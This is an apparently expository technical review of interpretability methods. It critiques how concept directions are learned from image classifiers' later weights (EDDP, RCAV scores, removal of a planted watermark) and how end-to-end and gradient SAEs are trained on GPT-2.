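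The entropy is at its maximum when all the logits are equal, which means that

(vₖ − v₁)·x̄ = c₁ − cₖ for k = 2, …, K

These are K − 1 linear conditions. For ResNet18, trained on Places365, there are 364 conditions on a 512-dimensional average, so the average can move freely in at least 148 dimensions without changing any class probability. EfficientNet has 1,280 dimensions at this layer and 1,000 classes, which leaves at least 281 dimensions free. In these networks, "the later weights" means a list of constants and the differences between class vectors.

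Even so, they supply information that activations lack. In the first section's PCA example, u₁ had 99% of the variance, but the output was 3·u₂. If that output is the difference between two logits and there is room for only one detector, the loss favours reading u₂, the direction PCA ranks last. With a detector that reads u₂ with a threshold of 0, a full shift makes the prediction uncertain on every input, whereas with one that reads u₁, the shift changes u₁ and leaves the prediction's confidence unchanged.

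With many classes, this becomes a condition on the whole set of detectors. A full unconstrained shift doesn't change the part of x̄ outside the span of the reading directions. For the logits to be equal for every image, that part can't affect the differences between them. Ignoring the ReLU, and assuming that image averages vary in every direction, each difference vₖ − v₁ has to lie within the span, so the detectors together must read everything the linear layer uses to separate the classes. The constrained version leads to the same condition.

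How much this narrows the search depends on the number of detectors. With 384 detectors on ResNet18, the span must contain up to 364 class differences, which leaves 20 spare dimensions, and 448 detectors leave 84. With 512, the span is the whole space and the condition holds automatically, so only the position of the meeting point is left to constrain. The smallest number of detectors tried on EfficientNet was 960. If its 999 class differences are independent, 960 detectors can't span them all, so the alignment can't be perfect.

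The number of detectors also matters for distractors. The method doesn't estimate distractor directions, and Doumanoglou and colleagues rely on the alignment loss to keep the reading directions tied to what the network uses. Suppose the linear layer ignores some distractor, so that every class difference is perpendicular to it. If the detectors span exactly the space of class differences, every reading direction is also perpendicular to the distractor, as accurate reading requires. Each extra detector adds a dimension along which the reading directions can pick up the distractor.

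### Where the hypothesis can fail

A classifier can also be uncertain because the evidence is strong but conflicting. In the two-class example, an activation of (10,10) produces the same uncertainty as (1,1), although detectors with thresholds of 1 would mark both concepts as present with high confidence. An image that shows a bed on one side and a pool table on the other could have this effect in a real network.

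This example shows that the two uncertainty regions don't always coincide. It doesn't contradict the loss, which only measures whether ambiguous concepts lead to an uncertain output. It also shows that an uncertain output is weak evidence that the thresholds are right, because detectors with thresholds of 10 and 10 would also get the best possible score. The clustering losses help rule out such detectors by penalising those that almost never respond.

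Ambiguous concepts can also produce a confident output. Suppose "bed" and "lamp" each add at most 2 to the logit for "bedroom", while "pool table" adds at most 6 to the logit for "games room". When all three concepts are half present, the logits are 2 and 3, and the network gives "games room" a probability of 73%. The loss would therefore penalise detectors with thresholds at the halfway mark, even though those thresholds are reasonable. One way to remove the penalty is to lower the threshold for "pool table" to a third. This does little harm if pool tables are nearly always clearly present or clearly absent, but it makes the detector worse if many patches fall in between.

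In general, the hypothesis requires that half-strength evidence for all the classes balances, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. The synthetic data that Doumanoglou and colleagues used for their first tests can't reveal the problem, because it had three concepts and three classes, with each class corresponding to a different pair of concepts. Given this symmetry, nothing would lead an ideal classifier to favour one class when all three concepts are at their midpoint.

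Another difficulty is that the fully shifted activations resemble no real input. On ResNet18, a real patch belongs to about 1.3 clusters on average, and the clustering losses are designed to keep that number low. The shift puts every patch on the threshold of several hundred concepts at once. A linear layer extrapolates predictably to such inputs, but a deeper downstream network, which was never trained on anything similar, could respond in ways that have little to do with its behaviour on photographs. Partial shifts may have worked better because they stay closer to real activations, though Doumanoglou and colleagues did not test this explanation.

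Removing most of the activation can also produce high entropy, whatever the detectors represent. If the shift and the ReLU together set every entry to zero, each logit equals its constant cₖ, and when those constants are similar, the output is close to maximally uncertain. For one photograph of a baseball field, fully shifting the representation reduced the logit of the correct class from 19.7 to 0.0003. Successful alignment could explain this drop, but so could an almost empty representation if the class constant were small. One logit near zero also doesn't show that the other 364 are equal to it.

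A direct test of the hypothesis would take real images whose patches score close to many thresholds and check whether the network is unusually uncertain about them. Ablations of the loss instead test whether training with it produces better directions, which can happen even if the hypothesis is only roughly right.

### The 2024 version of the idea

*Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) introduced the method as pure clustering, with losses that reward sparse and confident assignments. Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens (2024) added guidance from the network's later layers in *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers*, and reported relative gains of up to 45.8% in interpretability scores from all their changes combined.

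Like its successor, the 2024 method shifted activations and rewarded high entropy in the network's output, but it moved a patch back towards a detector's hyperplane only if the detector had classified the patch as positive. The implied hypothesis was that the network should be uncertain when no detector makes a positive classification. The method moved patches along the reading direction and did not estimate writing directions.

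In the worked example with thresholds of 1 and 1, only the first detector is positive for x = (3, 0.5). Moving x to that detector's hyperplane takes it to (1, 0.5), where the entropy is 0.663. Both detectors classify a second patch, (3, 0), the same way, but it ends up at (1, 0), where the entropy is 0.582. So how uncertain the network should be depends on how clearly the second concept is absent, which the 2024 hypothesis doesn't take into account. The newer method moves both patches to (1, 1).

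Clear absence can be evidence. In the baseball example, the absences of a train and a forest road were among the factors that most supported the prediction, which favours the newer hypothesis. But the older hypothesis describes a more realistic situation, because about 14% of the patches in the ResNet18 experiments activate none of the learned detectors, whereas a natural patch is unlikely to produce uncertain results on all of them.

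Doumanoglou and colleagues compared the two losses by putting the unconstrained alignment loss into the 2024 method and changing nothing else. They used two scores, both based on the overlap between the region a detector marks and the region human annotators labelled with the concept. The first score adds up the overlaps of all detectors. The second counts each distinct concept only once, so it is higher when the detectors cover a wider variety of concepts.

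| Network | Score | 2024 loss | Unconstrained alignment loss | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Total overlap | 69.43 | 67.30 | −3.1% |
| | Concept variety | 31.53 | 32.16 | +2.0% |
| ResNet50 | Total overlap | 131.73 | 158.76 | +20.5% |
| | Concept variety | 26.94 | 33.02 | +22.6% |

The reported improvement of "up to 22.56%" comes from the last row. The new loss did better in three of the four comparisons, but the improvement is large only on ResNet50. On ResNet18, one result improved slightly and the other got slightly worse. These small changes could easily be noise, since each case has only a single score and no error range.

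Both comparisons used as many detectors as dimensions (512 and 2,048), so by the argument above, the new loss could constrain only the single point where all the hyperplanes meet. Either that point's position matters a good deal for ResNet50's detectors, or part of the gain came from removing the 2024 loss, which pushed different patches towards different endpoints.

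## What the image-classifier experiments found

Doumanoglou and colleagues call their full method EDDP, for encoding-decoding direction pairs, and test two versions of it. EDDP-U uses the unconstrained alignment loss, while EDDP-C uses the constrained one and adds an orthogonality loss. The orthogonality loss pushes each concept's reading direction to be perpendicular to the other concepts' writing directions, so that a reading of "sky" doesn't pick up "boat". On synthetic data, where the true amounts of each concept ranged from 0 to 5, the learned reading directions recovered those amounts with a typical error of 0.06, compared with 0.31 without the orthogonality loss.

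### The networks and the baselines

The researchers again studied the last convolutional layer of each of the five image classifiers. ResNet18 recognises scenes, ResNet50 recognises actions in video frames (Moments in Time), and EfficientNet, Inception-v3 and VGG16 recognise the object classes of ImageNet. The activations come from Broden, a collection of 63,000 images in which people have marked 1,197 concepts pixel by pixel. For ResNet50, the researchers used a larger version with 210 action labels and 23,000 more images. EDDP searches for directions without these annotations, which the researchers use only afterwards to name and score the directions.

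The baselines are PCA, NMF and the network's single neurons, which are the axes of the activation space. Each method was tested with the number of directions equal to 75%, 87.5% and 100% of the layer's dimensions. NMF doesn't work on EfficientNet because some of that network's activations are negative, and with as many directions as dimensions, NMF returns the single neurons.

These baselines are weaker than the published methods built on them. Those methods usually analyse one class at a time, and some also re-rank the directions by the gradient of the class output, which depends on the later weights. Doumanoglou and colleagues omitted both steps because their own search uses no class labels. They also ran NMF on activations averaged down to a 2×2 grid, to save computation. The comparison therefore tests EDDP against basic decompositions but not against other methods that use the weights.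 It also includes no SAEs, no vision transformers, and no search for more concepts than the layer has dimensions, which is the setting where SAEs are normally used.

### How a direction gets a name and a score

An unsupervised method returns directions without names. *Network Dissection* (2017) introduced the standard way to label single neurons, and the same procedure works for any reading direction:

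1. Project every patch of every Broden image onto the direction.
2. Mark the patches above a threshold. For neurons, this is usually the top 0.5% of all values, as *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) describes. EDDP learns its own thresholds.
3. Enlarge the resulting map to the size of the image.
4. For each concept, divide the area that the detector and the annotators both marked by the area that either of them marked. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU), and it covers the whole dataset.
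5. Give the direction the name of the concept with the highest IoU, and call it interpretable if that IoU is above 0.04.

For example, suppose a detector marks 100 pixels, the annotators marked 400 pixels as sky, and 80 pixels are in both sets. The IoU is 80/(100 + 400 − 80), or about 0.19. The detector's precision is 80%, because 80 of the 100 pixels it marked are sky. Its recall is 20%, because it found 80 of the 400 sky pixels.

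*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the 0.04 threshold is surprisingly low and that nobody has justified it. Two regions of equal size reach an IoU of 0.04 when less than 8% of each overlaps with the other. *Network Dissection* had already reported that its qualitative results don't depend on the exact threshold, although the number of interpretable units does. The score can also be too harsh. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) points out that a unit that matches an ordinary concept will score badly if Broden has no label for it. Doumanoglou and colleagues show several EfficientNet detectors that fall below 0.04 but still seem to respond to a single kind of thing.

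### Interpretability

The table gives two scores for each method, with seven-eighths as many directions as the layer has dimensions. The first is precision, averaged over all detectors. The second is average precision, which combines the results at every threshold and so doesn't depend on the threshold the method chose.

| Network | Directions | PCA | NMF | EDDP-U | EDDP-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
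| ResNet18 | 448 | 0.25 / 0.16 | 0.67 / 0.43 | 0.83 / 0.53 | 0.82 / 0.49 |
| ResNet50 | 1,792 | 0.16 / 0.10 | 0.57 / 0.30 | 0.78 / 0.40 | 0.76 / 0.44 |
| EfficientNet | 1,120 | 0.28 / 0.19 | – | 0.76 / 0.39 | 0.74 / 0.39 |
| Inception-v3 | 1,792 | 0.28 / 0.17 | 0.60 / 0.32 | 0.86 / 0.58 | 0.89 / 0.62 |
| VGG16 | 448 | 0.28 / 0.16 | 0.62 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.30 | 0.61 / 0.30 |

EDDP does much better than PCA everywhere, and better than NMF on every network where both ran except VGG16. Some of its lead over PCA in precision comes from the thresholds. On ResNet18, the average patch sets off 8.89 of the 448 PCA detectors, so a typical PCA detector marks about 2% of all patches, whereas a typical EDDP-U detector marks 0.3%. A detector that marks more patches usually makes more mistakes. Average precision removes this difference, and EDDP-U still scores 0.53 against PCA's 0.16.

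EDDP also finds a wider range of concepts than NMF or PCA on ResNet18. The concept-variety score from the previous section is 32.07 for EDDP-U, 18.16 for NMF and 5.62 for PCA. EDDP-U has at least one detector above the 0.04 threshold for 222 concepts, compared with 194 for NMF and 65 for PCA. EfficientNet is harder, and only 225 of its 1,120 EDDP-U detectors reach 0.04.

On VGG16, EDDP-U shows no advantage over NMF when scored against Broden's labels, but it does better on a measure that doesn't use labels. For each detector, the researchers cropped the 100 image regions it was most confident about and measured the distances between the crops in CLIP, a model that places images with similar content close together. The average distance was 6.93 for EDDP-U and 7.44 for NMF, so the EDDP detectors may pick out coherent things that Broden's labels don't describe.

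With 512 directions on ResNet18, EDDP-C has a precision of 0.81 but a recall of 0.20. Classifiers trained on the labels have almost the same precision (0.84) and three times the recall (0.60). When the researchers merged all EDDP detectors that shared a label, recall rose to 0.35 and precision fell to 0.73. This suggests that EDDP often splits one human concept among several detectors, each of which finds a different part of it.

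These scores concern only the reading directions. To check that each writing direction belongs with its reading direction, Doumanoglou and colleagues started from images that contained a concept and changed the pixels to increase the reading at the patches where the detector had found the concept. They then fitted a line to the path the activations took. If the pair is right, this line should point along the writing direction. For about 90% of the pairs they sampled on ResNet18 and EfficientNet, the cosine similarity between the line and the writing direction was above 0.7. That allows angles of up to about 45 degrees, but two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The sample included only detectors that had passed the 0.04 test, so it provides little evidence about the rest.

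### How much of this comes from the later weights

EDDP differs from the baselines in many ways, but only the alignment loss uses the later weights. The researchers also trained the detectors without that loss, keeping the clustering losses.

| Network | Score | NMF | EDDP without alignment | EDDP-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Precision | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| | Average precision | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
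| | Concept variety | 18.16 | 29.00 | 32.07 |
| EfficientNet | Precision | – | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| | Average precision | – | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| | Concept variety | – | 16.02 | 16.54 |
| ResNet50 | Precision | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| | Average precision | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| | Concept variety | 19.00 | 30.81 | 34.17 |

On ResNet18, the alignment loss doesn't improve precision, but it adds 3.07 points of variety, about 22% of EDDP-U's lead over NMF. It accounts for the same share of the lead in variety on ResNet50. So most of the improvement over NMF comes from better clustering of the activations, which doesn't use the later weights. The main exception is average precision on ResNet50, where clustering alone barely beats NMF and the alignment loss accounts for 0.08 of the 0.10 difference.

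The geometry in the previous section predicts a modest effect, since the alignment loss can't choose among individual detectors.

Changes to the clustering had larger effects. An earlier version required all reading directions to be perpendicular to each other, and on ResNet18 it had a precision of 0.71 and a variety score of 26.4. Dropping that requirement raised precision to 0.88 but cut variety to 19.1. The researchers then added a loss that concentrates on patches belonging to many clusters, and another that penalises very large clusters. Together, the two losses raised variety to 29.0 and lowered precision to 0.83.

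Ordinary tuning can matter more than the alignment loss. On EfficientNet, the alignment loss raised the variety score by 0.52, while requiring a slightly wider margin between patches with and without a concept raised it by another 6.46, to 23.0. The researchers give no error ranges for repeated training runs, so the smallest differences in the table may not be reliable.

### Influence on the output

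Giving a direction a good label doesn't show that the network uses it, as *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* stresses. To measure influence, Doumanoglou and colleagues used RCAV (Robust Concept Activation Vectors), a test from *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021). They add a fixed multiple of a concept's writing direction to every patch of an image and check whether the probability of a given class rises or falls. The score is 1 if the probability rises on every image, −1 if it falls on every image, and 0 if the images split evenly. The original test used the reading direction, but the researchers switched to the writing direction for the reasons given in the first section.

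A method's overall influence score is the average absolute value of these scores over all its directions and classes. The numbers of directions are the same as before.

| Network | PCA | NMF | EDDP-U | EDDP-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| ResNet50 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| EfficientNet | 0.95 | – | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
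| VGG16 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

EDDP comes last or close to last on four of the five networks, even though it is meant to find directions the network relies on. Doumanoglou and colleagues see a trade-off between interpretability and influence. They suggest that a direction that is hard to interpret may mix several concepts and so affect many classes, while a more interpretable direction affects only a few and so has a lower average influence.

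The evidence for a general trade-off between precision and influence is weak. PCA and NMF differ greatly in influence only on ResNet18. On Inception-v3 and VGG16, they have the same influence, although NMF's precision is more than twice as high.

The explanation also fits badly with the way the score works. In the networks where only averaging and a linear layer follow, adding the same vector to every patch changes each class's logit by the same amount on every image, as long as nothing clips the new activations. Suppose there are three classes, and adding the vector raises the first logit by 2 and leaves the other two alone. The first class becomes more likely on every image and the other two become less likely, because probabilities add up to 1. All three classes get a score of 1 or −1, so the average is the highest possible, even though the direction affected only one logit.

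Now suppose the push raises the first logit by 2 and the second by 1. An image with probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80% moves to about 41%, 15% and 44%, so the second class gains. The same push moves an image with 80%, 10% and 10% to about 94%, 4% and 2%, so the second class loses. The second class's score is therefore between −1 and 1, which lowers the average. In this example, the direction that affects more classes gets the lower influence score, but the explanation only works if it gets the higher one.

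RCAV also ignores the size of the change. If the push had raised the first logit by 0.01 instead of 2, the scores would have been the same. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, notes that the TCAV score also ignores size and that one could use a measure of size instead. Doumanoglou and colleagues mention the problem when they discuss concepts that seem irrelevant to a class but score highly for it.

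This probably helps explain why every method scores about 0.95 on EfficientNet and Inception-v3, and why EfficientNet's single neurons do too. If a large push along a direction raises one logit far more than the rest, the probabilities of nearly all the other classes fall on nearly every image, whatever the direction represents. In that case, a score near 0.95 is weak evidence of how the network uses a concept.

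VGG16 is the only network where EDDP has the most influence, and it is also where EDDP loses its lead in precision. In its standard form, VGG16 is the only one of the five networks with several nonlinear layers after the layer under study, so a push can change different images' logits by different amounts. An alignment loss may help more when the later layers do more processing, but nobody has tested this, and one network isn't enough evidence to tell.

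To further support the trade-off, the researchers compared EDDP's writing directions with directions computed from labelled examples, which they assumed would be more interpretable. For each concept and class, they checked whether the labelled direction had a higher RCAV score than every EDDP direction with the same name. It did in 34% of cases, and because this is below 50%, they conclude that the labelled directions have less influence. However, 50% is the right benchmark only when each name belongs to a single EDDP direction. With about 1.5 interpretable directions per name, a labelled direction with no more or less influence than the others would score highest 40–50% of the time, and less often if ties were common. The result is therefore only weak evidence for their conclusion.

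### Counting the directions that matter

The average can hide which directions have a reliable effect and which have none. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* found that even random vectors get nonzero sensitivity scores, so RCAV includes a test against noise. For each detector, Doumanoglou and colleagues shuffled the labels of its patches 100 times and computed a noise direction from each shuffle. They then counted the directions with a significant effect on at least one class.

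| Network | No alignment | EDDP-U | EDDP-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 291 | 264 | 304 |
| EfficientNet | 93 | 107 | 673 |
| ResNet50 | 370 | 393 | 1,353 |

The unconstrained loss generally makes little difference. EDDP-C has a much larger number of significant directions on EfficientNet and ResNet50. On ResNet18, however, the number of significant direction-class pairs falls from 2,104 without alignment to 1,565 with EDDP-U and 1,692 with EDDP-C.

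EDDP-C adds both the constrained alignment loss and the orthogonality loss, so either could contribute to the large increases. The appendix separates their effects. Each cell below gives the number of significant directions, then the number of significant pairs.

| Alignment loss | Orthogonality loss | ResNet18 | EfficientNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | no | 264 / 1,565 | 107 / 243 | 393 / 570 |
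| Constrained | no | 322 / 2,285 | 426 / 714 | 1,154 / 2,250 |
| Unconstrained | yes | 296 / 1,786 | 668 / 1,445 | 1,676 / 7,946 |
| Constrained | yes | 296 / 1,892 | 673 / 1,484 | 1,353 / 3,913 |

Adding the orthogonality loss and constraining the alignment loss each raise the number of directions found when done alone. On EfficientNet, adding the orthogonality loss to the unconstrained version raises the count from 107 to 668. Once the orthogonality loss is in place, switching to the constrained version adds only 5 directions on EfficientNet and lowers the count on ResNet50 from 1,676 to 1,353. So the orthogonality loss, which uses only activations, can produce most or all of the increase on these networks without the constrained alignment loss. The researchers don't report a run with the orthogonality loss and no alignment loss, which would show whether the increase depends on the later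 weights.

The ResNet18 figures for EDDP-C also differ between the two sets of results (304 and 1,692 in one, 296 and 1,892 in the other), though the settings appear to be the same. Differences of that size are probably not meaningful.

The test is less strict than it seems. Because it covers so many pairs of detectors and classes, the researchers divide the usual significance level of 0.05 by the number of pairs. ResNet18 has 448 × 365, or 163,520, pairs, so the required level is about 0.0000003. But if the p-value is the share of the 100 noise directions that do at least as well, as in a related formula they give, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.01. A pair can then pass only by beating all 100 noise directions. If there were no ties, a direction that was itself noise would do that about once in 101 tries, so roughly 1,600 pairs could pass by luck. The number of ResNet18 pairs that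 passed ranges from 1,565 to 2,285.

*Robust Semantic Interpretability* warns about this kind of problem and says that the number of shuffles has to grow with the number of layers tested. Ties make lucky passes rarer, and ties should be common where most scores are close to 1 or −1, as on EfficientNet. The large increases on EfficientNet and ResNet50 suggest a difference between the variants, but the test can't show how many individual directions matter.

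### Removing a planted watermark

A more direct way to test a direction is to use it to repair a known fault. Doumanoglou and colleagues trained a small network to tell bishops, knights and rooks apart in pictures of chess pieces. In half of the rook pictures used for training, they printed the word "rook" as a watermark in the top left corner, and the network learned to rely on it. Accuracy was 93% on test pictures without the watermark, but when every test picture had it, the network called every piece a rook and accuracy fell to 34%.

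They then ran EDDP-C on the network's last convolutional layer. With six directions, one detector found the watermark with an IoU of 0.85. Its writing direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with a direction computed from labelled pictures with and without the watermark. RCAV gave it a score of 1 for rooks and −1 for the other two classes.

The repair changes each patch x to

x′ = ReLU(x − m·k·ŝ)

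where ŝ is the watermark's writing direction, m is the detector's confidence that the patch contains the watermark (from 0 to 1), and k is the amount needed to bring the reading down to its average in patches without one. Patches without a watermark have m close to 0 and hardly change. The network's weights stay as they were.

After the repair, accuracy on watermarked pictures rose from 34% to 65%, while accuracy on clean ones fell from 93% to 92%. Half of the watermarked bishops were still misclassified, and accuracy on watermarked rooks fell from 100% to 73% because the network could no longer use the shortcut. The test set has only about 63 pictures, so the improvement amounts to roughly 20 pictures.

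As a control, the researchers replaced ŝ with each of ten random directions and kept k the same. Nine made no difference, and the tenth raised accuracy by 15 points. Replacing the watermark's writing direction with its reading direction didn't help remove the watermark either, even though the reading direction was good enough to find it.

The search used the alignment loss throughout, in its constrained form and with its usual weight. But the experiment had no comparison run without this loss, so it doesn't show that the later weights helped. A printed word that always appears in the same corner is easy to cluster, and the clustering losses alone might have found it. The experiment does show that a writing direction found without labels can be used to remove much of a known fault.

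### Explaining a single prediction

The pairs can also divide up one prediction among concepts and places in the image. A concept contribution map does this for networks that end in averaging and a linear layer. It starts from the difference between the class's logit for the real image and its logit for a baseline, which is the ambiguous representation that the alignment loss produces from the same image. The contribution of concept i at one patch is

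(vₖ·ŝᵢ) × (amount in the patch − amount in the baseline)

where vₖ is the weight vector of class k. The first factor is the same for every image and gives the effect of one more unit of the concept on the class's logit. It needs the writing direction. The second factor varies from patch to patch and needs the reading direction. If the first factor is −2 and a patch has 3 units less of the concept than the baseline, the contribution is +6, so the concept's absence supports the class.

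For the photograph of a baseball field from the previous section, the largest positive contributions came from a batter's box, a baseball stadium, and the absence of a train and a forest road. Only 0.28 of the correct class's logit of 19.7 remained unexplained.

A small remainder doesn't show that the concepts are right. By construction, the image's representation equals its ambiguous version plus a sum of writing directions, so the contributions add up in much the same way for any set of directions that allows the shift, including meaningless mixtures. The quality of the directions and their labels limits how good the explanation can be.

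The method also needs a correction because the reading directions aren't perfectly perpendicular to the other concepts' writing directions. In the baseball example, the correction changed the sign of the contribution for eight of the concepts shown, including sky, wall, pool table and train. The absence of "train" had been one of the four main reasons given for the prediction. Doumanoglou and colleagues attribute these reversals to imperfect training and point out that several of the concepts had only small differences to begin with.

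They also used the pairs to edit a prediction. ResNet18 classified one photograph as a driveway with 69% confidence. Removing "road" from the patches that contained it lowered this to 30.5%, and adding "building" there changed the answer to an apartment building, at 22%. In a separate edit of the original photograph, replacing "building" with "airplane" changed the answer to a runway, at 57%. Both answers make sense, but the edits set each concept to the most extreme 0.005% of the values found in Broden. The network may respond differently to an ordinary road or building than to such a strong signal.

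## Training language-model features through the rest of the network

In most of the image classifiers above, little more than an averaging step and a linear layer followed the activations under study. In a language model, many nonlinear layers usually follow, so the later weights can't be reduced to a list of class vectors. The simplest way to use those weights is to replace an activation with an SAE's reconstruction of it, run the rest of the model, and measure how much its predictions change. Before 2024, researchers did this mainly to evaluate trained SAEs, but some have since also used it to train them.

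### Equal errors with unequal effects

A standard SAE's loss ignores the direction of an error. In the earlier two-class example, where the activation's two coordinates are the logits, the activation (3, 0.5) gives the first class a probability of 92%. Suppose one SAE reconstructs it as (4, 1.5) and another as (2, 1.5). Both have a squared error of 2. The first reconstruction raises both logits by 1 and leaves the probabilities unchanged, while the second lowers the first class's probability to 62%.

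In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) measured how large such differences are in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They added random perturbations to activations and recorded the change in cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. A perturbation's length correlated only weakly with its effect, and perturbations in different directions could differ in effect by up to a factor of 1,000. The dot product of the perturbation with the gradient of the loss generally predicted the effect better than length did, especially for small perturbations and in later layers.

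The errors can be bad enough to ruin a model's predictions. In an example from *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026), a model began its answers to two deduction puzzles sensibly, but when an SAE's reconstruction replaced its activations at layer 12, it predicted an exclamation mark instead. With a reconstruction at layer 24, its predictions stayed much closer to the original ones.

### End-to-end SAEs

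Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed the training loss so that errors cost what they do to the output. Each training step has three parts:

1. Run the model as usual and keep its next-token probabilities, p.
2. Run it again with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation at one layer, which gives probabilities q.
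3. Adjust the SAE to bring q closer to p while using few features. The model's own weights stay frozen.

The loss is

KL divergence between p and q + φ‖z‖₁

where z holds the feature coefficients and φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The KL divergence of q from p is Σ p ln(p/q), which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. In the example above, it is 0 for the reconstruction (4, 1.5) and 0.24 nats for (2, 1.5). Nothing in this loss compares the activation with its reconstruction.

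That omission leads to the main objection, which Braun and colleagues raise themselves. A reconstruction might produce the right output by a different route through the later layers. Suppose the rest of the network has two units, max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂), and outputs their sum. If the activation (4, 0) is reconstructed as (0, 4), the output is still 4, but it comes through the second unit instead of the first. The divergence is zero, although the reconstruction has replaced one variable with another.

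They therefore trained a second version with an extra term that compares activations at the later layers:

(β / (L − l)) · Σₖ ‖x̂⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁾‖²

Here l is the layer with the SAE, L is the number of layers, and k runs from l + 1 to L − 1. x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the original activation at layer k, and x̂⁽ᵏ⁾ is the activation there when the model continues from the reconstruction. In the two-unit example, this term would be the squared error between (4, 0) and (0, 4) at the units, which is 32. The sum skips layer l so that the SAE has some freedom to drop what the later layers don't use.

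Braun and colleagues trained all three kinds of SAE on GPT-2 small, each with a dictionary of 46,080 features. The table compares SAEs with roughly similar effects on the output. "Loss increase" is how far cross-entropy rises above its starting value of 3.139 when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The last two rows in each group are the KL-only version and the version with the later-activation loss.

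| Layer | SAE | Active features per token | Features ever active | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| | KL only | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| | KL + later activations | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| | KL only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| | KL + later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | Standard | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
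| | KL only | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| | KL + later activations | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

The standard SAEs needed at least about twice as many active features per token. The layer 10 rows slightly favor the end-to-end SAEs, because their loss increases are higher. At layer 6, with equal numbers of active features, both end-to-end versions added less than 45% as much loss as the standard one. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but extra computing time doesn't explain the gap, because giving the standard SAE twice the data or a larger dictionary made no noticeable difference.

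The leading principal component in layer 10 is a real counterpart to u₁, the high-variance coordinate that had no effect on the output. It mostly reflects the unusually large activations at the first token of a text. When Braun and colleagues replaced its value at every other position with one from a different text, the output diverged by only 0.01, less than for any other of the top 30 components. The standard SAE still reproduced the component faithfully. In a map of both dictionaries, one region contains features that point away from this component. The standard SAE had 593 features there, and the SAE with the later-activation loss had 2.

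Some of the savings come from coarser features. At layer 6, the end-to-end dictionary had features that responded to "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts, while the standard one had separate features for phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "posted by". On automated interpretability, the SAEs with the later-activation loss scored about the same as standard ones with similar numbers of active features, and higher at layers 2 and 6 than standard ones with similar loss increases.

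### Whether the computation takes the same route

The objection proved correct for KL-only training. At every later layer, the activations after a KL-only reconstruction were much further from the originals than those after a standard SAE reconstruction, although the outputs were about equally close. Reconstructions for tokens after the first averaged only 31% of the original length at layer 6 and 15% at layer 10. GPT-2 rescales activations to a standard size before each layer processes them, which hides much of the shrinkage, and smaller coefficients also incur a smaller sparsity penalty. But each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, so shrinking the total at one layer changes its size relative to everything added afterwards.

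KL-only SAEs also learned quite different features when trained with two different random seeds, so many dictionaries can apparently produce the same outputs. Standard SAEs and those with the later-activation loss learned similar features under both seeds. This stability may not extend to larger SAEs, since Paulo and Belrose found a 30% overlap between seeds in Llama 3 8B.

The later-activation loss fixed much of the problem. An SAE trained with it had nearly the same errors in the last layers as a standard SAE and used about half as many active features. Its reconstructions still shrank, to 56% of the original length at layer 6.

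However, the loss is a squared error, so at each later layer it again treats errors of equal length alike. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this may push the SAE towards features that matter less to the output. The loss also compares only the residual stream between layers. In the two-unit example, the total is 4 in both cases, so a comparison made after the addition would show no difference. This is less likely in a transformer, since the residual stream carries any difference forward, but a layer could still arrive at a similar total with different neurons or attention heads.

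Even matching every later activation wouldn't show which features the model uses. In the earlier red-square example, one combined feature and separate features for colour and shape give the same reconstruction. All later activations and the output are therefore the same too, so neither the KL term nor the later-activation term can distinguish the two options, and the sparsity penalty is still lower for the combined feature. Passing the reconstruction through the rest of the model helps determine what information the dictionary keeps, but has much less influence on how the dictionary divides that information into features. Uncertainty Region Alignment had the same weakness.

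### Gradient SAEs

Olmo and colleagues kept the ordinary reconstruction loss but changed the rule for selecting active features so that it takes the later layers into account.

They started from a TopK SAE, which computes a reading zᵢ for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. A gradient SAE ranks the features by

zᵢ · (1 + β|dᵢ·g|)

instead, where dᵢ is the feature's writing direction and g is the gradient of the model's cross-entropy loss with respect to the activation. The product zᵢ|dᵢ·g| estimates how much the loss would change if the feature were removed. The constant β sets how much this estimate counts. Olmo and colleagues used β = 100,000, which sounds extreme, but the average size of dᵢ·g for groups of features they sampled was only about 0.00002 to 0.00003. The gradient term therefore typically counted two or three times as much as the reading itself.

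Suppose only one feature can be active. Feature A has a reading of 4 and β|d·g| = 0.5, so its score is 6. Feature B has a reading of 2 and β|d·g| = 4, so its score is 10. A TopK SAE would keep A, but a gradient SAE keeps B, and B's coefficient is still its reading of 2. Because training updates only the features the SAE keeps, the dictionary gradually fills with directions that affect the loss.

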